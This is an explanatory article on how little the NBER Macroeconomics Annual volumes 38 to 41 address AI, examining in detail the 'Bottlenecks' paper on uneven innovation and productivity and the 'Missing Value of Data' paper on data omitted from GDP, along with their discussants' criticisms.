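# The NBER Macroeconomics Annual on AI, automation and economic growth

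## What the Annual is and how much of it concerns AI

The *NBER Macroeconomics Annual* is a yearly volume of research papers in macroeconomics, the study of whole economies, including growth, inflation, employment, credit and the policies that affect them. Each volume, published by the University of Chicago Press, comes from a conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private non-profit research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to NBER's *Annual Conference on Macroeconomics*, Stanley Fischer organised the first meeting in 1986. Later organisers include Ben Bernanke, who went on to chair the US Federal Reserve, and Olivier Blanchard, who became chief economist of the International Monetary Fund. The stated aim is to gather new research on questions that matter for policy, and the work ranges from applied theory to statistical studies of trade and financial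 markets.

Very little of the NBER Macroeconomics Annual concerns artificial intelligence. The four most recent volumes, numbers 38 to 41, come from the conferences of 2023 to 2026. Of the sixteen papers in the table below, two bear on how AI might affect economic growth, and neither is chiefly a model of AI. One team asked why rapid innovation in some industries has added so little to overall productivity. The other tried to estimate how much value official statistics miss when firms accumulate data.

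### How a volume comes about

The conference organisers generally also edit the book. They commission a few papers, usually four or five in recent years, and invite two discussants for each. A discussant is an economist who criticises the paper at the conference and then writes a signed comment, which the press prints directly after the paper. The conference takes place in spring. NBER's *Conferences and Meetings, Summer 2026* (2026) dates the 41st to 16 and 17 April 2026, with John Leahy, Valerie Ramey and Giovanni Violante as organisers.

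According to the NBER, authors and discussants at the 2025 conference had 20 minutes each, and the remaining 15 minutes went to questions. Each paper had two discussants, so a session lasted 75 minutes and the discussants spoke for twice as long as the authors. In print, the papers get more space than the comments. Leahy and Ramey (2026), in *NBER Macroeconomics Annual 2025, volume 40*, gave 269 pages to the four papers and 96 to the eight comments, or about one page of comment for every three of research. The split was more even for a paper on statistical method, which had 42 pages and 34 pages of comment.

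Authors can revise their papers between the conference and publication, and sometimes the title changes too. Adrien Auclert and Deborah Lucas each commented on a paper called "Inflation's Impact on American Households", which was published as "Inflation's Fiscal Impact on American Households" in *NBER Macroeconomics Annual 2024, volume 39* (Eichenbaum, Leahy and Ramey, eds., 2025). A discussant's objection may therefore apply to an earlier draft, so it is worth checking whether the published paper still contains the disputed number or claim.

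At an academic journal, an editor sends a submitted manuscript to anonymous referees, who report in private and recommend accepting it, rejecting it or asking for changes. Readers almost never see these reports. The Annual's editors instead choose their authors in advance, and the critics sign their names. Their objections stay in print even where the authors have not answered them. Publication in the Annual is therefore weaker evidence of a paper's quality than acceptance at a strict journal, since no anonymous referee had the chance to stop the paper. But readers also get the case against it from someone who has worked through the details.

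The critics come from much the same circle as the authors. Kyle Herkenhoff was an author in volume 38 and a discussant in volume 40, while Dean Corbae was a discussant in volume 39 and an author in volume 40. Gertler (2026), in *Comment on "Macroeconomic and Fiscal Consequences of Quantitative Easing"*, assessed a paper for a conference he had once helped to organise. The critics are therefore experts, but they probably also share the authors' assumptions about what a good macroeconomic model looks like, which matters for a subject as unfamiliar as AI.

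The NBER also publishes working papers, which are separate from the Annual. Economists affiliated with the NBER circulate them to get comments before publication, without peer review or discussants. The same study can appear in both places. *The Missing Value of Data* (Bhutani, Ordonez and Veldkamp, 2026) came out as working paper 35266 in May 2026, a month after the conference, with a note that it would appear in volume 41 of the Annual. Most NBER working papers, including many on AI, never appear in the Annual.

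### The contents of volumes 38 to 41

The table gives main titles only. Each volume is named for the year of its conference, but the printed book can come out much later. The 2024 volume, for example, came out in March 2025.

| Volume (conference) | Editors | Papers | Technology, AI or growth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 (2023) | Eichenbaum, Hurst, Ramey | *An Anatomy of Monopsony*; *Inflation Strikes Back*; *Bottlenecks*; *Aggregate Lending and Modern Financial Intermediation*; *Long-Term Expectations and Aggregate Fluctuations* | *Bottlenecks*: technology and growth. The other four: no |
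| 39 (2024) | Eichenbaum, Leahy, Ramey | *Bankruptcy Resolution and Credit Cycles*; *The International Monetary Transmission Mechanism*; *Inflation's Fiscal Impact on American Households*; *The Dominant Role of Expectations and Broad-Based Supply Shocks in Driving Inflation*; *Heterogeneity and Aggregate Fluctuations* | None of the five |
| 40 (2025) | Leahy, Ramey | *Putting Economics Back into Geoeconomics*; *Local Projections or Vector Autoregressions?*; *Trade-Offs over Rate Cycles*; *Credit Scores and Inequality across the Life Cycle*; keynote, *Convergence?* | None of the four, nor the keynote |
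| 41 (2026), partial | Ramey, Violante | *Macroeconomic and Fiscal Consequences of Quantitative Easing*; *The Missing Value of Data* | *The Missing Value of Data*: technology and the measurement of GDP. Quantitative easing: no |

The row for volume 41 lists two papers, but the volume has at least three, because the study by Bhutani and colleagues is its third chapter. The counts here exclude unlisted papers, so they are firm for volumes 38 to 40 and provisional for volume 41.

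Six of the sixteen papers deal directly with inflation or monetary policy. According to the NBER summary, Mary Amiti and colleagues in volume 38 traced the recent rise in inflation to supply-chain disruptions and labour shortages, which interacted with loose monetary policy and a shift in spending from services to goods. Three papers in volume 39 examine how US interest-rate changes spread abroad, what inflation costs households through the tax and benefit system, and how far expectations and supply shocks drive prices. A paper in volume 40 compares interest-rate cycles since the 1970s. In volume 41, *Macroeconomic and Fiscal Consequences of Quantitative Easing* (Adrian, Erceg and colleagues, 2026) found that central banks' large-scale bond purchases can lift output and reduce public debt when an economy is in a deep slump with interest rates near zero.

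Satyajit Chatterjee and colleagues, in volume 40, modelled credit scores to study how scoring and inequality affect each other over a lifetime, and whether scoring with full information would leave people better off. A slightly looser count could include their paper, because a credit score is a statistical prediction about a person, related to what machine-learning systems produce, but nothing in the paper depends on the technology improving. The keynote is no closer to AI. In *Convergence?*, Blanchard (2026) reviewed forty years of mainstream macroeconomics with the help of a survey of researchers, and the NBER summary gives his finding as substantial convergence in method.

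Economists classify research with the codes of the *Journal of Economic Literature*, in which the letter O covers development, innovation, technological change and growth. The catalogue entries for volumes 39 and 40 have codes for business cycles, monetary policy, statistical methods and international finance, but none under O. The data paper in volume 41 has two O codes, one for innovation in general and one for empirical work on growth and productivity.

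The NBER is interested in AI, and its research on the subject had outlets other than the Annual. Its list of meetings for April to June 2026 includes three with AI in the title, on economic measurement, healthcare and financial markets. The Annual's coverage of AI is probably limited because it has room for only four or five papers a year, and because the worst inflation in four decades arrived just before the first of the Annual conferences covered here.

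*The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek 2026) is a separate book from the Annual, with its own editors. It collects sixteen studies of what would happen to an economy if machines could think as well as people or better, on subjects including innovation, market structure, employment, inequality, the concentration of power and possible existential risks. "Transformative AI" means AI that would change the economy about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Like the Annual, the book prints comments, including one by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) on a chapter about work and growth once machines match human abilities.

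### Two measures: productivity and substitution

What the Annual does offer on AI is indirect, and it runs through two standard concepts.

Labour productivity, the simplest measure of productivity, is output per hour of work. Syverson (2026), in *Understanding AI and Productivity*, puts its growth in the United States at about 1.5% a year in the 2010s, roughly half the pace of the 1995 to 2004 boom, and at about 2.2% a year since the middle of 2022. Compounded over ten years, growth of 1.5% a year would raise output per hour by 16%, while 2.2% would raise it by 24%.

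Labour productivity can rise simply because workers have more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of capital and labour combined, and its growth is the part of output growth that more inputs do not explain. Economists compute it by subtraction:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × capital growth) − (labour's share of income × labour growth)

Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 4% and hours worked by 1%, and that a third of national income goes to the owners of capital and two thirds to workers. Extra capital then accounts for 1.33 percentage points of growth (a third of 4) and extra hours for 0.67 (two thirds of 1). The remaining 1 point is TFP growth. Output per hour rises by about 2%, half from TFP and half from additional capital per hour.

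The distinction matters for AI because a boom in data centres first raises output by adding capital, as a boom in warehouses would. It raises TFP only if the economy produces more with the same amount of capital and labour. Because TFP is calculated as a remainder, errors in the other measurements end up in it. Measured TFP is too low if statisticians miss some of what firms produce, and it can be too high if they miss some of the capital firms use.

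The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input, or one task, can replace another. It is the percentage change in the ratio in which firms use two inputs, divided by the percentage change in relative price that caused it, with output held constant. If machines become 10% cheaper relative to labour and firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 0.5. When the elasticity is one, the two changes offset each other and the split of spending between the inputs stays the same. When it is below one, economists call the inputs complements, meaning that firms need both and the scarce one limits output.

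How much this limit matters is easiest to see with two tasks. Take a laboratory that designs drugs and then tests them, and let *A* be its capacity for design and *B* its capacity for testing. A standard formula for its output *Y*, with equal weight on the two tasks and an elasticity of σ, is

*Y* = (½*A*^ρ + ½*B*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Design and testing capacity both start at 1, so output is 1. AI then makes design a hundred times more productive but leaves testing unchanged. With an elasticity of 0.5 (ρ = −1), output rises to 1.98. Even an infinite improvement in design would raise it only to 2, because testing would still limit output. With an elasticity of 2 (ρ = ½), more design can make up for scarce testing, and the same hundredfold improvement raises output about thirtyfold.

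## The 2023 volume: why fast innovation in a few industries may not raise growth

In the drug laboratory, slow testing limits the gains from faster design. In *Bottlenecks*, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2024) looked for a similar limit between industries, where slow progress among some suppliers might hold back innovation in the industries that buy from them. Between 1990 and 2010, annual patent grants in the United States rose from 99,000 to 208,000, and computing, communications and electronics made up about 87,000 of the additional 109,000. They wanted to explain why US TFP growth has nonetheless been minimal since the mid-2000s, and slower still in many other rich countries.

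Other writers had drawn opposite conclusions from these trends. Ray Kurzweil and others looked at the pace of invention and expected an age of abundance driven by superintelligent machines. Robert Gordon looked at the productivity figures and concluded that the most useful technologies were already in use. Official statistics may also miss much of the growth. The authors accept that the statistics miss some, but doubt that this explains the slowdown. Statisticians almost surely missed growth after the Second World War too, when many new consumer goods appeared. In addition, the industries that later used information technology most intensively did not grow faster than the rest.

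### How uneven progress slows an industry

The paper's main example is the car battery. The 1997 Toyota Prius had a nickel metal hydride battery that could only assist a conventional petrol engine, however good the car's electronics were. Batteries had become a bottleneck because the other parts of the car had improved faster. Lithium-ion batteries, which store much more energy for their weight, later made mass-market electric cars possible, along with battery-powered drones and more on-board computing power.

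In the model, each industry combines labour with inputs from its suppliers, and from time to time it makes an innovation that raises its productivity by a fixed proportion. The rate at which innovations arrive in industry *i* is

φ_i = H( Σ_j α_ij h(A_j) )

Here *A*_j is the productivity of supplier *j*, α_ij is that supplier's weight in the industry's costs, and *h* and *H* are increasing functions. If *h* is concave, each further improvement in a supplier has less effect than the one before, so extra progress by a leading supplier cannot make up for an equal shortfall in a lagging one.

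If an industry has two equally important suppliers, the productivity of both might grow by 2%, or one might grow by 4% and the other not at all. Average growth is 2% in both cases, but the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is zero in the first and 4 squared percentage points in the second. If *h* is the square root, which is concave, the average of *h* over the two growth rates is 1.41 in the first case and 1 in the second. If *h* is the square, which is convex, the averages are 4 and 8, so the uneven case has the higher value. The theory alone does not determine whether *h* is concave or convex. The authors think concave is more realistic, and they used the data to check.

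Here, a lagging supplier slows the arrival of new and better products. Unlike slow testing in the laboratory, it does not limit current output especially tightly, because the elasticity of substitution between production inputs is one.

### The main estimates and the dispute over the data

The authors switched from productivity levels, which are not well defined across industries, to growth rates, and estimated

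ΔTFP_i = β_mean *M*_i + β_var *V*_i + controls + error

with *M*_i = Σ_j α_ij ΔTFP_j and *V*_i = Σ_j α_ij (ΔTFP_j − *M*_i)²

ΔTFP_i is an industry's TFP growth over five years, and *M*_i and *V*_i are the mean and variance of its suppliers' growth over the same period. Both the mean and the variance give more weight to suppliers on which the industry spends more. The controls include a term for each five-year period, which removes booms and slumps common to all industries. The hypothesis is that β_var is negative.

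The spending weights come from the US government's input-output tables, which record every five years what each industry buys from the others. For TFP, the authors used the NBER-CES database, which covers 462 narrowly defined manufacturing industries. Six five-year windows between 1977 and 2007 give 2,772 observations. They also ran the analysis on the whole economy from 1987 to 2007, adding 42 broader industries outside manufacturing. The table gives their estimates of β_var, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate at least about twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

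| Version | Manufacturing, 1977–2007 | All industries, 1987–2007 |
|---|---|---|
| All industries count equally | −0.744 (0.121) | −0.905 (0.158) |
| The same, with a trend for each industry | −0.912 (0.118) | −1.087 (0.191) |
| Larger industries count for more | −0.617 (0.255) | −0.303 (0.280) |
| The same, with a trend for each industry | −0.624 (0.198) | −0.712 (0.280) |

All eight estimates are negative, and seven are more than twice their standard error in size. The exception, −0.303, comes from the version that covers the whole economy and gives large industries more weight, which is arguably the most relevant to national growth. With industry trends added, that version's estimate is also more than twice its standard error.

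With the first coefficient, the customer industry grows only 0.03 percentage points less over five years with the 4% and 0% pair than with the even pair. The effect rises steeply as suppliers' growth rates diverge, because it depends on squared distances. If suppliers grew by 40% and 0%, rather than 20% each, the customer industry would grow 3 points less. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, doubling the variance goes with TFP growth about 0.9 points slower, which implies that growth rates among a typical industry's suppliers differ by roughly ten points over five years.

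Computers and electronics strongly influence the result because extreme suppliers matter so much. When the authors left that sector out, the manufacturing estimate became larger but much less certain, at −1.231 (0.587). With industry trends, it was −1.197 (0.624), which falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the authors describe it as significant.

The paper's two discussants were John Fernald of INSEAD, a business school, and Jennifer La'O of Columbia University, according to NBER's *38th Annual Conference on Macroeconomics* (2023). In *Comment on "Bottlenecks"* (2023), Fernald and his coauthor Eugenio Piga call the paper thought-provoking but mainly question its data. They point out that the NBER-CES figures look very different from those in other productivity datasets.

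Part of the problem lies in the cost shares used to calculate TFP, since errors in the shares cause errors in TFP. Fernald had raised this with the authors and proposed a correction. They adopted it, rescaling the shares to match the national accounts, and got very similar results when they repeated their main analysis. Fernald and Piga agree that this problem does not undermine the finding and that correcting it, if anything, strengthens it.

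Their other test did undermine it. They repeated the analysis with higher-quality data, though for fewer and broader industries, and the sign reversed, so uneven progress among suppliers was, if anything, good for growth. This would make *h* convex in the model, like the square in the example above. They conclude that the harm from unbalanced innovation is an intriguing conjecture but falls "short of proven fact".

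The published paper contains no direct reply to this re-estimation, but two of its own checks are relevant. The authors found a similar pattern when they grouped their US data into 30 broad industries, so broader categories alone probably do not explain the reversal. They also studied 30 industries in the United States and eight European countries, using a separate productivity dataset for Europe. In that sample β_var was −0.820 (0.211), though the effect weakened when larger industries were given more weight. The international result is some evidence that the finding does not come only from one odd database. But the sign for the United States seems to depend on which productivity figures are used, and the better-measured figures go against the hypothesis.

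### How much of the slowdown it could explain

Uneven innovation can explain a slowdown only if it has also become more uneven. In the authors' data, the variance of TFP growth across manufacturing industries has roughly tripled since the early 1970s, and computers and electronics account for much of the rise. To estimate how fast manufacturing TFP would have grown if the variance among suppliers had stayed at its 1977–87 level, the authors multiplied the increase in variance by the estimated coefficient (−0.624 for manufacturing) and subtracted the result from actual growth.

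For 1997–2007, this raises growth from 3.3% to 6.5%. The regressions measure growth over five-year windows, so these figures probably correspond to about 0.7% and 1.3% a year. For 1987–97, growth would have been 1.5 percentage points faster than in the decade before, instead of 0.8 points slower.

Acemoglu and colleagues state this result more strongly in some places than in others. In the introduction, they write that the rise in variance explains "essentially all" of the manufacturing slowdown, in an accounting sense, and that without that rise growth in 1997–2007 would have been slightly faster than in either earlier decade. In their detailed results, that decade still has a mild slowdown even without the rise. In the abstract, they claim only that it explains "a substantial share" of the slowdown. They had already softened their central claim before the conference. In a February 2020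 draft, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2020) proposed that productivity growth had been disappointing because innovation was unbalanced. In the April 2023 conference draft, Acemoglu, Autor and Patterson (2023) added "in part". The abstract's version is the safest to rely on, and the authors call the magnitudes suggestive and far from definitive.

Fernald and Piga object that the exercise leaves out the changes in productivity growth that most need explaining: the slowdown after the early 1970s, the acceleration in the mid-1990s and the second slowdown in the mid-2000s. This is a serious problem for the counterfactual, because the decade it treats as the weakest, 1997 to 2007, mostly overlaps with the productivity boom of 1995 to 2004. Manufacturing can do badly while the whole economy does well, but the datasets disagree, so it is uncertain whether manufacturing slowed this much. And since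 the data stop in 2007, they cover very little of the weak growth since the mid-2000s that the paper begins with.

A smaller exercise identifies the industries involved. In 1997–2007 the leaders included computers, storage devices and semiconductors. Among the bottlenecks, whose slow growth added most to the variance, were pharmaceutical preparations, printed circuit assembly and turbine generators. The industries most held back by uneven suppliers included surgical and medical instruments, gas engines and industrial valves. If growth in the ten fastest industries had been 20% lower, and growth in the slower half just high enough to keep the average the same, manufacturing TFP growth would have been 0.6 points higher. (The body of the paper has a cut of 0.2 percentage points in place of 20%, which looks far too small to produce that effect.)

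In the model, an improvement in any supplier always helps its customers, so the results are not a reason to slow down the leading industries. The gain in the exercise comes from moving progress to where it is scarce, and it is unknown whether a government could do that cheaply. Uneven progress may be the best an economy can manage if research costs society more in batteries than in software, but a better balance is available if research follows fashion or distorted prices. The authors cannot tell which case applies and warn against strong policy conclusions. Chicago Booth's article about the research, *Lopsided Innovation Causes Productivity Slowdowns*, has a title that states their hypothesis as fact. It describes one policy that did aim at a bottleneck, the US stimulus law of 2009, which put billions of dollars into battery technology and a charging network for electric cars.

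### Could something else produce the pattern?

A shared cause, such as a technology that stops improving, can slow growth in an industry and its suppliers in the same decade, and in the regression this could look like an effect of one on the other. To reduce this risk, the authors predicted the mean and variance of US suppliers' growth from growth in the same industries in France, Germany and the United Kingdom, and used only the predicted part. The estimate hardly changed, at −0.902 (0.385) compared with −0.876 (0.155) without this step.

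That helps against shocks confined to the United States, but not against worldwide ones, which would also affect the European industries. The European figures were also fairly weak predictors, and the authors call the method a partial remedy. A check on timing gives more support. If uneven growth among suppliers slows an industry, uneven growth among them over the next five years should not slow it now, and the authors found no sign that it does. They did find that an industry also tends to grow more slowly when growth among its customers is uneven. In manufacturing, when they allowed each industry its own trend, this link remained clear even after they accounted for suppliers, so some of the influence may run from customers to suppliers.

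Prices are another possible cause. When a supplier becomes more productive, its product gets cheaper, and customers buy more of it and produce more. This would not change correctly measured TFP, which already allows for the extra inputs, but it might change TFP that is badly measured. The authors therefore added the mean and variance of suppliers' prices to the regression, and β_var was −0.686 (0.232), close to the original. Adding employment instead gave −0.703 (0.118). Neither control removes the effect, but they cannot correct every error in the TFP figures, and Fernald and Piga's criticism is about those errors.

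La'O's *Comment on "Bottlenecks"* (2023), which NBER credits to La'O and Piga, draws on research about this channel between suppliers and customers. It cites Enghin Atalay's *How Important Are Sectoral Shocks?* and a study by Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat of how shocks spread through production networks when inputs are specific. Acemoglu and colleagues also cite Atalay, on what happens when the elasticity of substitution between inputs differs from one. A change in one industry can then alter production in others through prices and quantities, without affecting anyone's ability to innovate. Acemoglu and colleagues control for prices and employment to address that possibility.

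The authors also used patents to measure innovation without relying on TFP. They sorted US patents into 633 technology classes and treated the classes that a patent cites as its suppliers of ideas. Where patenting grew more unevenly across the cited classes, the citing class produced fewer new patents. The coefficient on the variance was −0.959 (0.266). When larger classes are given more weight, a one-standard-deviation increase in variance is associated with patent growth about 4 percentage points lower over five years, against an average of 9%.

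This evidence avoids the disputed productivity data, but it is less robust than the TFP results. Without the group of patents that includes computing, the coefficient shrinks to −0.102 (0.260), which is indistinguishable from zero. With US firms' patents only, it is −0.323 (0.218). The relationship is also mostly negative at the level of individual firms, but it turns positive in one version that compares each firm with its own past. The authors suspect that firms with many years of no patents cause this. Patent counts also don't measure how useful inventions are, and the authors note that the link between patents and productivity in their sample is modest.

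### What the paper implies about AI

The model and the estimates do not include AI. The paper mentions AI only in passing, as one of many technologies that depend on the transistor and in the remarks on superintelligent machines and earlier research. In that research, Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that productivity gains from AI will arrive late because firms first need complementary investments and skills. Acemoglu and colleagues add that the length of such a delay depends on how quickly lagging industries catch up. The abstract of Fernald and Piga's comment does not mention AI.

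Any application to AI is therefore an inference. AI that mainly speeds up software and chip design would make progress more uneven, since computing already leads, but AI that speeds up drug development or chemistry would help industries the authors list as bottlenecks. In that second case, their framework implies a rapid takeoff in overall productivity, a prediction they call "perhaps even rash". They leave open whether markets tend to direct research towards bottlenecks or away from them.

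The estimated equation is also a poor guide to a very fast AI industry. One more point of growth in a supplier raises the average, which helps customers, but it can also raise the variance, which hurts them. With the first coefficients for manufacturing (0.810 on the mean and −0.744 on the variance), the net effect per unit of spending share is

0.810 − 1.488 × (supplier's growth − average supplier growth)

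Once a supplier grows about 54 percentage points faster than the average over five years, the equation implies that still faster progress by that supplier would slow the industries that buy from it. This contradicts the model behind the equation. The equation is an approximation for moderate differences between suppliers, and an AI industry could easily fall outside that range.

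## The 2026 volume: data, AI and what GDP misses

Firms collect data from their customers and use them to make better decisions, but much of the value of those data never enters gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of the final goods and services a country produces. Bhutani and colleagues estimate the missing value at about 1.5% of US GDP. Both of the paper's discussants praised the idea, but one thinks the defensible figure is about a third of that.

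### Why GDP misses data

When a firm buys a machine, statisticians count the purchase as investment because the machine will be useful for years. Data can stay useful too, which makes them intangible capital, meaning lasting productive assets without physical form, such as software and know-how. But firms get much of their data as a by-product of selling things, so there is no purchase to record.

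GDP also misses data barter, in which people pay for a service with their data instead of money. Suppose a shop hands over food worth $1 in return for data worth $1. If the customer paid for the food and then sold the data separately, the two transactions would total $2. In the barter no money changes hands, and the recorded value is zero. If the new data that firms gain in a year are worth *D*, corrected GDP is

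GDP = (*C* + *D*) + (*I* + *D*) + *G* + *NX*

where *C* is consumption, *I* investment, *G* government spending and *NX* exports minus imports. The *D* next to consumption is the discount that customers received for their data, and the *D* next to investment is the asset that firms gained. Official GDP is therefore too low by 2*D*. If firms gave no discount, customers paid the full price in money and only the investment is missing. For cases in between, the authors assume that a firm charging μ times its marginal cost gives a discount of *D*/μ, so that GDP is too low by (1 + 1/μ)*D*.

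One correction lowers measured TFP by adding to measured capital, and the other raises it by adding to measured output. The authors do not estimate the net effect.

### Estimating a firm's data from its forecasts

Data that a firm collects for itself have no market price, so Bhutani and colleagues start from what data do for a firm. They reason that a firm with more data should predict its own revenue better. They don't claim this is the main use of data, but revenue depends on demand, marketing and market conditions, so a firm that forecasts it well can probably predict those well too.

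In their model, the conditions a firm faces, θ, have one part that carries over from year to year and another that is pure chance. The firm chooses an action *a*, such as how much to produce, and loses profit in proportion to (*a* − θ)². Its best choice is to act on its forecast of θ. The authors define its stock of data as the precision of that forecast:

Ω = 1 / (expected squared error in forecasting the persistent part of θ)

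Halving the expected squared error doubles the stock.

The forecasts come from guidance, managers' public statements of the sales they expect. The paper compares annual sales guidance with actual sales at US listed companies, excluding utilities and financial firms. It uses only forecasts made in the first quarter of a firm's financial year, before quarterly results could help managers predict the year's sales. The sample has 12,525 observations from 2003 to 2022, each covering one firm in one year. The median squared error was 0.0023, which corresponds to missing actual sales by about 5%. The mean was nine times as large because some forecasts were badly wrong.

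Part of this accuracy needs no private data. The authors used public information, namely each firm's long-run average and its figure for the year before, to predict its revenue relative to its assets. They then removed the part due to pure chance and scaled the results to fit the median firm. The expected squared error was 0.0063 with the public prediction and 0.0018 with the firm's own forecast. The corresponding precisions are 159 and 563, and the difference of 404 measures the firm's private data.

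Data lose their value as conditions change. The share of the stock that a firm loses in a year is

ζ = 1 − 1 / (ρ² + Ω/ϕ)

where ϕ is the public precision of 159 and ρ, estimated at 0.815, measures how strongly conditions persist. For the median firm this gives a depreciation rate of 76%. A firm with a stock of 318, twice the public level, would lose 62%. The better-informed firm loses more because a precise forecast is more sensitive to a shift in conditions. At a rate of 76%, about 308 of the 404 units of private data are new each year.

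### From precision to a share of GDP

To estimate what more precise forecasts are worth, the authors measured how gross profit (sales minus the direct cost of goods sold) varies with forecast errors. They compared each firm with its own past, adjusting for its size and for changes common to all firms each year, and found that a 1% smaller squared error is associated with 0.011% more gross profit. The median firm's own forecast has an expected squared error 71% below that of the public prediction, which corresponds to about 1.4% more gross profit.

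Causation could also run the other way, since a more profitable firm has more transactions and so collects more data. The authors found that 1% higher gross profit in one year is associated with a 0.43% smaller squared error in the next. They chose the model's parameters so that a panel of 1,000 simulated firms would roughly reproduce both relationships. The match is close for the effect of errors on profits (−0.010 in the model, −0.011 in the data) and looser for the effect of profits on errors (−0.346 in the model, −0.428 in the data).

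The value of a year's new data is then the firm's value with all its data minus its value without the new data. For the median firm, this comes to about $700 per employee per year in 2002 dollars. Doubling this figure to include barter and multiplying it by total US employment gives 1.5% of GDP. Adjusting for market power, with prices 26% above marginal cost, lowers the result by only about 0.1 percentage points.

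The extrapolation to all workers affects the estimate far more than the adjustment for market power. If only the firms in the sample had valuable data, the missing amount would be about 0.1% of GDP. The other 1.4 percentage points depend on the assumption that schools, restaurants and building firms gain as much from data, per worker, as a typical listed company that publishes sales forecasts. However, the smallest fifth of firms in the sample had more valuable data per worker, so extrapolating from those firms would have raised the estimate.

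Some of the profit may also come at the expense of other firms. A retailer that uses data to win customers from a rival earns more, but the economy does not produce more. Bhutani and colleagues argue that their regressions partly allow for this, because gains and losses within the sample would weaken the link between accuracy and profit. That seems doubtful, because if a firm with better forecasts takes business from its rivals, a comparison between firms will still show accuracy and profit rising together, even though total profit is unchanged.

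### Fernald's objections

John Fernald, who also criticised *Bottlenecks*, calls the paper "terrific" and its method a proof of concept. But in *Comment on "The Missing Value of Data"*, Fernald (2026) points out that the paper estimates only half of its headline figure. It uses evidence on forecasts and profits to estimate missing investment at about 0.75% of GDP. The other 0.75% is the barter, which the paper assumes to be equal in value.

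He gives two cases in which firms pay for data and GDP misses no consumption. If Quaker Oats pays focus group members $100 each to discuss a new flavour, they spend the money and statisticians record what they buy. If the pharmacy chain CVS gives a second $10 bottle of shampoo free to customers who use a discount card, the accounts correctly show two bottles sold at $5 each. The shampoo case is more damaging because a discount in exchange for data is exactly what the authors mean by barter. They would presumably reply that the bottles are still worth $10 each and that the customer paid the rest in data, but statisticians value goods at the prices people pay.

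Fernald accepts that GDP misses a great deal of consumption. He cites work by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who used online choice experiments and valued free digital services at several percent of GDP. But he objects to inferring this consumption from firms' forecasts, because forecast accuracy and consumption can move in opposite directions. In 2020, forecasts became much less accurate, but households kept using free maps and videos.

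He also thinks 0.75% is too high for the investment alone, because the public prediction uses only the previous year's results, whereas managers issue their guidance some weeks into the new year, when everyone knows more. The method attributes all of that extra knowledge to private data, even though some of it is public.

The clearest example is 2008, when the estimated value of data rose sharply. The authors interpret this as a surge of information gathering in a financial crisis. Fernald found that firms most often issued their 2008 guidance in February. By then the downturn was public knowledge. At the Federal Reserve's January meeting, Janet Yellen, then president of its San Francisco branch, had described the economy as "at, if not beyond, the brink of recession". A prediction based on sales in 2007, a fairly normal year, was bound to do badly, so firms could beat it without special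 data.

Fernald takes a third off the estimate, which leaves about 0.5% of GDP, and says that the size of the cut is subjective. A rough calculation suggests that it is not extreme. In the model, profit falls in proportion to the expected squared error, which private data reduce from 0.0063 to 0.0018. A better public prediction would remove a third of the benefit of private data if its expected squared error were 0.0048, about a quarter lower than the authors' benchmark. Up-to-date figures on retail sales, orders and employment might well achieve that in a year like 2008, though perhaps not in a calm one. Fernald notes that the authors could fix the problem by adding the public data available on the date of each forecast.

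He also worries about the high depreciation rate, because it means that data are "barely a capital stock at all". GDP counts machines but not the materials that firms use up in making other products, because the price of the final product already covers them. If firms use up most of their data within a year, the case for counting data as investment is weaker.

Fernald compares his 0.5% with other estimates for 2022. Research and development, which US statisticians have counted as investment since 2013, was about 3% of GDP. José Bayoán Santiago Calderón of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates that databases firms build for themselves would add another 3%. INTANProd, a European-led project with a much broader definition that includes branding, training and organisation, estimates about 9.5%. Half a percent for a single use of data is plausible beside these figures. The estimates cannot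 be added together because they may count some of the same spending.

### Papanikolaou's objections

The other discussant, Dimitris Papanikolaou, asks in *Discussion of The Missing Value of Data* (2026) whether forecast errors measure data at all. Papanikolaou cites research showing that managers make predictable mistakes. One study of Italian firms found that they react too little to new information, and another, using US managers' expectations, found that the managers react too much. In either case, a firm with plenty of data can still forecast badly, and the method would then classify it as short of data.

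Good management could also explain the link between forecast accuracy and profit. A capable team may forecast well and also set better prices, hire better people and design better products, in which case the extra profit does not come from data. After Papanikolaou raised this, the authors began comparing each firm with its own past, which removes any lasting difference in management. The estimated effect fell by half, from 0.022 to 0.011. This comparison still cannot separate the effect of better data from that of hiring a better chief executive. Papanikolaou suggests looking at events that changed firms' access to data for reasons outside their control, such as the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation. If firms that lost more data then forecast worse and earned less, the causal claim would be much stronger.

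Bhutani and colleagues also checked their measure against employment. Firms in industries with more database and network administrators made smaller forecast errors, but their gross profits were slightly lower. They conclude that forecasts are a better guide to the value of data than staffing is. Papanikolaou finds the check unconvincing because good managers might both forecast well and hire such staff. He proposes searching firms' annual reports to see whether the better forecasters make more use of customer data.

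His remaining concern is rare disasters. The model treats an unexpected shortfall as no more costly than an overshoot of the same size, and assumes errors follow a normal distribution, in which extreme misses are very rare. Real firms may value data mostly because it occasionally prevents a catastrophe, such as running out of stock or cash. Scaling everything to the median firm could then discard the most informative cases. The paper finds that new data had almost no value in 2020. Information about how bad things might get, however, was arguably worth more that year than in any other.

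Confusing good management with good data makes the estimate too high, while biased forecasts and neglected disasters could make it too low. Fernald's 0.5% is not adjusted for any of these problems, so it is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### A missing level is not missing growth

If measured GDP is 1.5% too low every year, it still grows at the same rate as true GDP. Measured growth is too low only while the percentage gap widens.

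Suppose measured GDP grows by 2% a year for 15 years, while the gap between true and measured GDP rises from zero to 1.5%. True GDP then grows by about 2.1% a year on average, so the missing growth is 0.1 percentage points a year. If the gap rose only to Fernald's figure of 0.5%, the missing growth would be 0.03 points a year. By comparison, US labour productivity growth was roughly 1.5 points lower in the 2010s than in the boom of 1995 to 2004.

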